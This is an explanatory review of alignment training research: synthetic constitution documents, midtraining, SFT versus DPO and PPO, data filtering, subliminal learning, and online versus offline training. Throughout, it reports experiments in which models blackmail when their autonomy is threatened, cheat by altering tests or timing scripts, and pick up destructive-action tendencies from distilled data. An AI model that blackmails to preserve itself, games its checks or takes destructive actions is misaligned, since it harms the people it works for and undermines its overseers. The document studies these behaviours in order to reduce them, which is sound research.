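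Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution. A base model wrote the stories with the constitution in its prompt. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the test, but training on them still reduced misbehaviour significantly.

For the larger dataset, Claude listed about a hundred types of document and divided them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It wrote several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote each one. A final scoring pass removed documents that didn't fit the constitution. Claude was told to use a range of tones, some critical of the constitution, but not to invent experts, dates or links, which could teach falsehoods to the model trained on the documents.

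This method, with an emphasis on positive fiction, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on one dataset of over 300 million tokens had lowered the rate to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million. The researchers also wrote roughly 12,000 stories that describe how a character keeps calm, sets boundaries and handles self-criticism. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many were about ordinary difficult conversations. It isn't clear whether the psychological detail was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

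A rate of 19% is still high, and the documents contained a hundred times as many tokens as the advice data. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the advice experiment started with a finished Claude model and the document experiment with a base model. After the documents, the models were trained only with SFT on generic chats. Their training therefore meets the weak sense of "alone" but not the strong one, because Claude wrote most of the documents and the chats came from Anthropic's RL training.

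### Why documents taught facts better than chats

To test whether the format mattered, Kutasov and colleagues converted each dataset of documents into chats. Claude wrote a question for each document, and a lightly rephrased version of the document became the answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately than models trained on the chats, and made up less about it. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

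The researchers' explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and learns from chats mainly how an assistant behaves. If the assistant in a chat says something unfamiliar about the constitution, the model could learn that the statement is true, or that the assistant makes things up on this subject. It wouldn't learn the latter from a document. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers say they don't fully understand the effect.

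Among the experimental models, those that recalled facts about their constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less, which suggests that the training taught more than recitation. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, so the correlation doesn't prove that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think themselves, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

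*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative objection. Synthetic articles describe a world that no other text refers to, so a capable model may recognise them as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them. Leaving out invented names and dates reduces the contradictions, but the articles are still fabricated. None of the experiments on blackmail rates tests for this distrust.

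### Documents first, then examples

Examples alone often don't make clear what a model should learn from them, but documents can resolve the ambiguity. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this using two specifications that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers turned each specification into a set of synthetic documents and trained a separate copy of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on each set.

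Both copies then went through SFT on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the chats showed these values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. It is known as midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their specification explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After training on the documents, the models went through SFT on simple one-turn conversations, which were very unlike the test.

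The main baseline was SFT on conversations that include written reasoning about the specification. OpenAI introduced this method in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) and used it for o1 and its other early reasoning models. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and had it reason about them before answering. A judge model, which could also see the rules, filtered the results. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, with the rules removed from the prompts. Unlike Sun and colleagues, OpenAI kept the reasoning so that the model would learn to recall the rules and apply them.

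In a second stage, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with the same judge supplying the reward. People wrote the rules but none of the example answers. OpenAI also ran ablations comparing SFT alone, reinforcement learning alone and the two together to see what each stage contributed. According to the paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, the supervised stage gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning refined that reasoning. OpenAI was therefore already treating curated reasoning in 2024 as a starting point for optimisation rather than a substitute for it.

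Li and colleagues report these average rates of misbehaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT on conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also beat the baseline on both models. That could be useful for monitoring, because training directly on written reasoning may make that reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. However, the baseline leaves out the reinforcement learning half of deliberative alignment. The table therefore compares two ways of using curated data, and doesn't show that midtraining beats the full method.

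The advantage also shrank as the number of conversations grew. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed only about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed a sixtieth as many conversations without reasoning, or a tenth as many with it. But when Qwen3-32B was trained on up to 80,000 conversations with reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, and both versions came close to zero. Midtraining may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed, at least for some models. It could still help in harder situations, but this test can't show that because both versions score almost perfectly.

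### Rules with and without reasons

OpenAI's model specification relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on explaining values. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by writing three specifications around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into many more detailed rules. The last two were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

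Adding detail to the rules and adding explanations both reduced misbehaviour. Explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify something harmful. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time. More detailed rules cut the rate to 12%, and explanations cut it to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 6% to 2% with detailed rules and to zero with explanations. Explanations seem to make rules harder to misuse in this way, but the experiment doesn't support leaving out the detail.

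*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that safety behaviour generalised better from simple rules combined with example cases than from long, code-like lists of rules. The method uses reinforcement learning to train the model on its own reasoning about the cases, so richer guidance can help in reinforcement learning as well as in SFT.

### A direct comparison with a preference loss

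Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a post from June 2026, tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash and also compared SFT with preference optimisation. The researchers wrote a document describing the traits they wanted. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated scenarios, answered them with the relevant trait in its prompt, and refined the answers in a separate conversation. The researchers removed the trait from the prompts and mixed the resulting data with ordinary SFT data.

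They tested the model in four settings unlike these one-turn conversations:

- A client with delusions tries to get the model, acting as a therapist, to confirm them.
- An agent can meet a performance target by breaking a constraint.
- An agent faces a threat to its autonomy or a conflict with its goal, as in the agentic misalignment test.
- An auditor model spends five turns trying to make the model violate one of its traits, and changes its approach as it goes.

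SFT improved results in all four settings, with mild to significant gains. Document training helped in most of them and often added to the gains from SFT. General ability hardly changed.

The researchers then replaced SFT with DPO. Each preferred answer came from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the trait in its prompt, and each rejected answer from the same model without it. Ordinary DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answers without raising that of the preferred ones. A bounded variant was sometimes slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable. Google DeepMind concluded that it wasn't worth using.

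This is good evidence for the weak sense of "alone", because the starting model had been through SFT but no preference training. It also contrasts with the chat experiments, where DPO clearly helped. One possible reason is that the model could still learn something new through SFT from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not from the preferred answers in Ai2's pairs. The result doesn't support the strong sense, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost certainly been through preference training.

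The researchers also found a problem that checking examples one at a time can't catch. To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they wrote many examples in which it did so. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model began asking for clarification of questions such as "What is 1+1?". They eventually had a model read examples in batches, list the recurring patterns and count them across the dataset.

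Document training was much harder to get right. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and the model often lost general abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't yet reliably act on them. Lost abilities can also distort a safety test, because a model that can no longer use its tools can't misuse them, and it may invent a principled reason for not trying. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind found the critique and rewriting stage the most important, and it recommends saving the most expensive model for that stage.

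### How easily the effect breaks

Developers would most like documents to teach behaviour that no example demonstrates. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out work that doesn't mention cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

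When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, which repeats the cheese result on a much larger model. The researchers then changed 164 of the assignments, or 2%, so that the cheapest crew won even though the charter required another, and the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions knew the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

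The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. All the models learned those five from the examples, whether or not they had been trained on documents about the charter. For the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and the score of Gemma-3-27B, a smaller Google model, from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents contained worked examples of these two rules, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced those documents with descriptions. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning models on some rules of an invented programming language made them less likely to follow the others.

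Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect that leading developers have better methods. Their charter is also more arbitrary than most ethical principles. A model that has learned to be honest in one setting can probably work out what honesty requires in another, but nothing about a crew's skill rating implies how to break a tie between two crews. Even so, the 2% result is worrying, because a real post-training dataset could easily contain that proportion of examples rewarding something other than the stated principles.

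*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, an earlier OpenAI post from March 2026, reports a disappointing result with a different kind of document. Researchers trained one model on 340 million tokens about AIs that choose well in fictional scenarios, and another on the same amount of text about AIs that choose badly. The first model did better on questions similar to the documents. On more realistic chat tests, the two usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. The three models' average scores on the agentic tests didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made safety more prominent to the model without determining whether it would choose well or badly. The researchers tested the models after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may also have weakened the effect.

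These documents described what AIs did in a fairly narrow range of scenarios. Anthropic's documents, by contrast, covered a whole constitution in many formats, and those from Li and colleagues explained the reasons behind a specification. The negative result therefore doesn't refute the positive ones, but it shows that a lot of text about well-behaved AIs isn't enough by itself.

### What curated data leaves to reinforcement learning

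Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. They neither claim nor believe that these methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in training that encourages it. Reward hacking is getting a high score by cheating, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. If cheating keeps earning reward, reinforcement learning will keep making it more likely, even if the model was trained on documents about honesty. The 2% experiment suggests that a small amount of contrary training may be enough to override a principle learned from documents.

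Reinforcement learning can also produce good behaviour that generalises. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the subjects it had trained on, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that SFT on safety reasoning could damage a model's general reasoning, depending on the quality of the dataset, while reinforcement learning improved safety more consistently across kinds of risk.

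Much of what worked at Anthropic didn't depend on the loss function. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of their experiments because it was quicker, but they report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chats they used for reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools in these chats, and a human user was always present, but its behaviour on the agentic tests improved noticeably faster than without these additions.

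## Which training stage sets a model's values, and can removing examples change them?

Anthropic's experiments improved a model's behaviour by adding data before or during SFT, but a finished model has normally gone through reinforcement learning afterwards. If that later stage determines the model's values, carefully curated SFT data will matter little. A developer can check by comparing the model after SFT with the finished model.

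Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a post from June 2026, describes this comparison. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's usual SFT, and tested them against the production models in several ways:

- An agent can reach its target by breaking a constraint.
- A single prompt poses an alignment dilemma. A judge model decides whether the model chose wrongly and whether it recognised the test.
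- Some requests are harmful and others only look harmful, to measure both unsafe answers and needless refusals.
- An agent has to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script that it can't edit. The score is the share of attempts in which it cheats.
- Judge models look for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

The SFT-only models scored about the same as the production models across these tests. The cheating result is perhaps the most surprising, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek reward. The overall result also surprised the researchers. They warn against applying it to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini.

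Readers of the post raised three good objections. One asked how the pretrained models would have scored without SFT, since the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Another suggested that Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case a stronger version could change a model's values. A third asked what counts as SFT. If it includes training on answers from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, the result supports only the weak sense of "alone".

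### Opinions form early in SFT

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through training and tested their opinions every 100 to 500 steps. They started with prompts that people from 75 countries had written for chatbots, and kept 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on a topic $T$ is the average of these probabilities:

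$$v_\theta(T)_s=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big]$$

Here $s$ is one of the three stances, $\mathcal{X}_T$ is the set of questions on the topic, and $p(s\mid x,y,T)$ is GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that answer $y$ to question $x$ expresses stance $s$. The drift during a training stage is the value at the end minus the value at the start. If support for immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is 15 percentage points. This measures only the opinions a model expresses, which are much narrower than its behaviour as an agent.

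The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat or Alpaca. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutrality by 38 points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca hardly changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support by 15 points.

These drifts match the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions. The models trained on WildChat seem to have picked up this tendency, although nobody had selected for it.

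### Why common preference data changes little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). They describe the resulting drift as minimal. On abortion, training on UltraFeedback moved no stance by more than 13 points. But on climate action, it raised support by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, which isn't small compared with the effect of SFT.

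They think the drift is mostly small because the two answers in a typical pair express nearly the same values and differ more in length, tone or writing style. For example, if both answers to a question about immigration are neutral, learning to prefer one gives the model little reason to become more or less neutral.

To test this, the researchers made pairs with a wide gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The researchers labelled the supportive answer as preferred in one run and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. The table shows how many points the preferred stance rose for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

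| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | 5 | 44 | 24 |
| Climate action, oppose | 4 | 57 | 2 |

With DPO, these pairs changed the model's opinions far more than SFT had. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO only partly shifts a model towards a stance that SFT made unlikely. That fits the results on immigration, but opposition to abortion rose by 90 points, which is close to the largest rise possible.

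PPO barely changed this model's values, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. The learning rate for DPO was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, so the table doesn't compare the three algorithms on equal terms. PPO had much more effect on models trained with SFT on Alpaca, raising their opposition to immigration by 37 points and to abortion by 35. The paper prints the same figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

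Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values when the preferred and rejected answers clearly differ in values. If a developer trains on ordinary pairs and sees little change, the pairs are a more likely explanation than the method.

### Does an early lead survive reinforcement learning?

Kutasov and colleagues asked whether the benefits of their documents and SFT data would last through later training. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

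- One had only SFT on generic chat and agent data, mostly harmless tasks such as maths and coding.
- One trained on documents about Claude's constitution, followed by the same generic SFT.
- One trained on the documents, followed by high-quality SFT data about avoiding harm.
- One trained on the documents, followed by high-quality SFT data in which the model answers questions about its values and beliefs.

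All four versions then went through reinforcement learning in the same environments, which rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that were better aligned at the start kept their lead throughout on the agentic misalignment test, questions about the constitution and a broad automated audit. They misbehaved less and also showed more of the behaviour that the researchers wanted.

Reinforcement learning also improved the baseline but didn't close the gap. In a related run, Kutasov and colleagues put a small model through a reduced, alignment-focused version of Anthropic's post-training. Its rate of agentic misalignment fell only slightly and levelled off early. At least in these experiments, more reinforcement learning of the same kind did not make up for a worse starting point.

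The test was fairly gentle, because the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objects that Anthropic didn't show that the effect survives reinforcement learning that rewards different behaviour, and doubts that it would. The objection is fair, since some rewards for coding and other tasks may favour cheating.

The results from Google DeepMind, Bhatia and colleagues, and Anthropic are reasonably consistent. Pretraining and SFT give a model a set of values, and later training leaves them mostly in place unless its rewards or comparisons favour different ones, which ordinary preference pairs hardly do. Anthropic's harmlessness rewards favoured much the same values as the documents and were applied equally to all four versions, so the differences between the versions remained.

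Later stages can still introduce bad behaviour by accident. *Probe-based data attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a harmful behaviour that appeared in Ai2's OLMo 2 models during DPO. The researchers ranked the preference pairs by how much they seemed to contribute to the behaviour. Repeating DPO without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or with their preferred and rejected labels swapped, reduced it. Sycophantic agreement also rose after DPO in Olmo 3. "SFT sets the values" therefore describes some common recipes well but doesn't hold in general.

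### Deleting examples often fails

If a bad trait comes from SFT, the obvious remedy is to find and delete the examples that teach it. Rosser and Lee tried this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, using a scaled-down version of Olmo 3's SFT stage. They trained on about 25,000 examples with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

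The researchers chose seven behaviours that seemed to increase with SFT, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They then scored every training example for its likely contribution to each behaviour. One method used a language model as the judge, another used a simple classifier on the trained model's internal activity, and others estimated an example's influence from activations or gradients. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and trained the model again.

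Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced refusal, but for the other behaviours it was rarely better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the 10% that scored highest didn't make the model validate feelings any less. Even removing all the bold formatting from the training answers didn't change how often the model used bold.

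Filtering did work when the trait came from one identifiable source, so the scoring methods weren't simply bad. As a check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge scored worst cut this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random cut it only to 13.9%.

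The other behaviours probably had no such source. When the researchers trained only on coding problems, most of them still appeared, though refusal didn't increase. Olmo 3 had already seen a lot of assistant-style text during midtraining, so SFT of almost any kind may have brought out a character the model had already learned. But some of the measured change may just reflect a model learning to stay on task, since the low-cost version gave a usable answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's own SFT model.

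### Replacing answers works better

Google DeepMind ran a more revealing experiment in a follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*. The researchers studied three traits that Gemini showed after SFT and some other models didn't:

- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- Blackmail: the model makes a threat in a modified version of the agentic misalignment test.
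- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it's wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. Both traits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, and the result was similar with answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because only the answers changed, they must have caused most of the difference.

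The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. Using an automated judge, they found 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 where either answer involved role-play. For each group, they either replaced the answers or deleted the prompts. The table shows how changing the date prompts affected date confusion, and how changing the role-play prompts affected blackmail.

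| Who answered the other prompts | What happened to the selected prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept Gemini's answers | Present |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deleted | Still present |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Switched to Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Olmo's teachers | Kept Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Olmo's teachers | Deleted | Still absent |
| Olmo's teachers | Switched to Gemini's answers | Present |

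Replacing about 5% to 7% of the answers was enough to remove or introduce a trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Deleting Gemini's answers about dates doesn't teach the model another way to handle dates, so it falls back on whatever the remaining Gemini answers suggest. Replacing them with Olmo's answers gives the model examples of a different way to handle dates.

Blackmail was easier to introduce than date confusion. Almost every group of Gemini answers that the researchers added to Olmo's data raised the blackmail rate. One group contained only the prompts where at least one of the two answers was a refusal, which numbered 89, less than 1% of the dataset. When the researchers mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, but blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini answers and varied more. They suspect that Gemini blackmails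 because it tends to treat the scenario as role-play, and that the student learns this tendency.

Lack of ability may explain a little of the result for blackmail. Models trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often. But even when they noticed it, they were the least likely to take it.

### Seven possible explanations

Before running these experiments, the researchers listed seven reasons filtering might fail. The results for date confusion and blackmail count against most of them.

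| Possible explanation | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning: a teacher's answers carry its traits even when they have nothing to do with those traits | Unlikely, since Pro and Flash started from different parameters |
| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini character learned in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
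| The model infers from its SFT answers what kind of assistant it is, and adopts that assistant's other traits | Still possible, with mild support from the random mixtures |
| The SFT prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, since new answers to the same prompts changed the traits |
| Some prompts cause the trait, whatever the answers | Unlikely, for the same reason |
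| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Unlikely, since answers from other teachers removed it |

The two remaining explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model learns from Gemini's ordinary answers to be suspicious of surprising claims, and later doubts the date. It may have generalised from mild cases of the same habit, or it may have inferred that a suspicious assistant wrote the answers. In both cases, a filter that looks for obvious date confusion will miss the cause.

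Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. Gemini's SFT prompts may lack something that reduces negative emotion, or Gemini's data may include answers to frustrating prompts that Olmo's data doesn't contain. An Olmo base model trained on Olmo's data also expressed less negative emotion than Gemini trained on the same data, so pretraining seems to matter for this trait. Developers therefore can't assume one explanation covers every trait, even within one model.

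### What subliminal learning can explain

Subliminal learning could explain why a trait survives filtering. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A script discards any output that contains anything except numbers. The developer fine-tunes a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The student then says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

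The original theory applies when the student and teacher start from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. Suppose a small change $\delta$ to those parameters made the teacher love cats. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in a model's output on some input for a small change in its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its own parameters change by

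$$\Delta\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\approx\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore moves in a direction that agrees with the teacher's change, or at worst is unrelated to it. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its matrix is also different, and the result is no longer guaranteed.

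Later experiments show that shared starting parameters help a great deal but aren't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small student models on number lists. When student and teacher came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than every control did, with a median increase of 35 points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

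A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students were trained on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model. The student built on that Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because models that share a base can represent a trait in similar internal directions, but this similarity does not hold across families.

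Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA update, disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and usually weakened or vanished if the system prompt changed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found it when training all the parameters of a small Pythia model.

Google DeepMind argues against subliminal learning on the grounds that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting parameters. Given the later evidence, this difference makes strong transfer unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The replacement experiment is probably better evidence. The researchers replaced the 734 answers to date prompts but kept more than 9,000 other answers written by Gemini. If Gemini's answers passed on date confusion regardless of their subject, most of the confusion should have remained. It disappeared,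 so the content of the answers must matter.

A filter can still miss a trait that passes through apparently harmless data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this with agents trained on data from a teacher model that favoured destructive actions. The researchers applied a keyword filter, then had a language model inspect the remaining 1,200 records. It removed only one. The rate of transfer averaged 41.8% with this extra check and 35.5% without it. That difference probably means little because results varied widely between runs, but the check didn't prevent the transfer.

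### Who writes the answers

These results suggest that changing the answers removes a trait more effectively than deleting the worst ones. In Anthropic's experiments, too, filtering with a judge lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while better-written answers helped far more.

Deleting examples is still worth trying when a trait has a concentrated source, such as a batch of bad financial advice, or when SFT directly teaches the behaviour, as it seems to with refusal. But a developer should compare the result with that of deleting the same number of examples at random, because a small improvement may come simply from training on less data.

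How far curated data can replace optimisation also depends on the teacher. Google DeepMind points out that if a developer can give a teacher a good behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models becomes easier. The later models can skip that optimisation only because the teacher has already had it.

In Google DeepMind's experiments, student models trained on answers from Gemini, Kimi or GLM tended to score higher on date confusion and blackmail when their teacher did, although the scores didn't match exactly. A developer who changes teachers to remove one trait can therefore introduce others, and should test the new teacher for them before training on its answers.

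## Why does online training usually beat training on fixed data?

A developer who trains a model on a teacher's answers fixes the dataset before training begins. In online training, the model produces new answers as it trains, and a reward model usually scores them. This generally works better, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The reward model learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, so its score for a new answer is a guess based on them. By the data-processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. DPO learns directly from the human comparisons, so it ought to do at least as well as a method that first trains a reward model on them.

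### When the two methods give the same model

Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions the two methods are equivalent. In the simplest case, there is no reference model. Online training first picks a reward function from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of functions that the reward model can represent:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_i-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

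This is the usual reward-model loss, summed over the human comparisons. Online training then looks for the language model that earns a high reward while keeping its answers varied:

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{online}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{H}(\pi)$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$. Offline training has only one step, minimising the first formula over language models with $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ in place of $r(x,y)$.

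Now suppose that reward models and language models are equally expressive, so that $\mathcal{R}$ contains exactly the log-probabilities of the available language models. Both methods then start with the same minimisation over the same functions, so both find $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the offline model. The second step of online training makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$. These probabilities already add up to one, so online training ends with the offline model.

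The proof assumes that every optimisation reaches its exact optimum. The same result holds for DPO and KL-penalised RLHF if the language model can represent the best possible solutions, regardless of how many comparisons there are or how varied they are. It is also plausible to assume that the reward model and the language model are equally expressive, since developers often build the reward model from the same network as the language model and replace only the last layer.

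A related proof shows that the simplest, linear version of SPIN has the same average gradient as plain SFT. SPIN treats each example answer as preferred and a fresh sample from the model as rejected, but in this version the fresh samples add nothing.

### The gap appears anyway

Swamy and colleagues then ran an experiment that matched the theorem as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The language model and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human comparisons. For offline training, they ran DPO on those comparisons. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and they ran DPO on the best and worst. Both used the same DPO settings.

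Online training had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons. Online training also did better on the training objective itself, so its advantage didn't come only from exploiting the judge. A round of online DPO improved a model that had already been through offline DPO on the same comparisons, and improved it more than a second pass over those comparisons did.

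The training was only loosely online, because the model wrote all its summaries in one batch before each round. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of one refresh of the data rather than of continuous sampling. The human comparisons, however, covered summaries from many models.

### Five explanations that fall short

One explanation is that fresh samples are inherently valuable because they show the model the answers it is likely to give. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the samples help when their labels are predicted from old data. In principle, a developer could compute the best model for a given reward model without sampling.

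Another possible explanation is that DPO fails to keep the model close to its reference. This probably contributes, but adding a proper KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, and SimPO works well with no reference model. The summarisation experiment also used the same form of regularisation in both conditions.

Extra examples might also make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier. To test this, the researchers had the model summarise the posts from the SFT dataset as well, which nearly tripled the online training data but hardly changed the win rate.

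Online training can improve on offline training even without varied data, which might benefit reward models more than language models. To test this, the researchers made a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the better of each pair. Online DPO still improved a model that had already been through offline DPO on this data.

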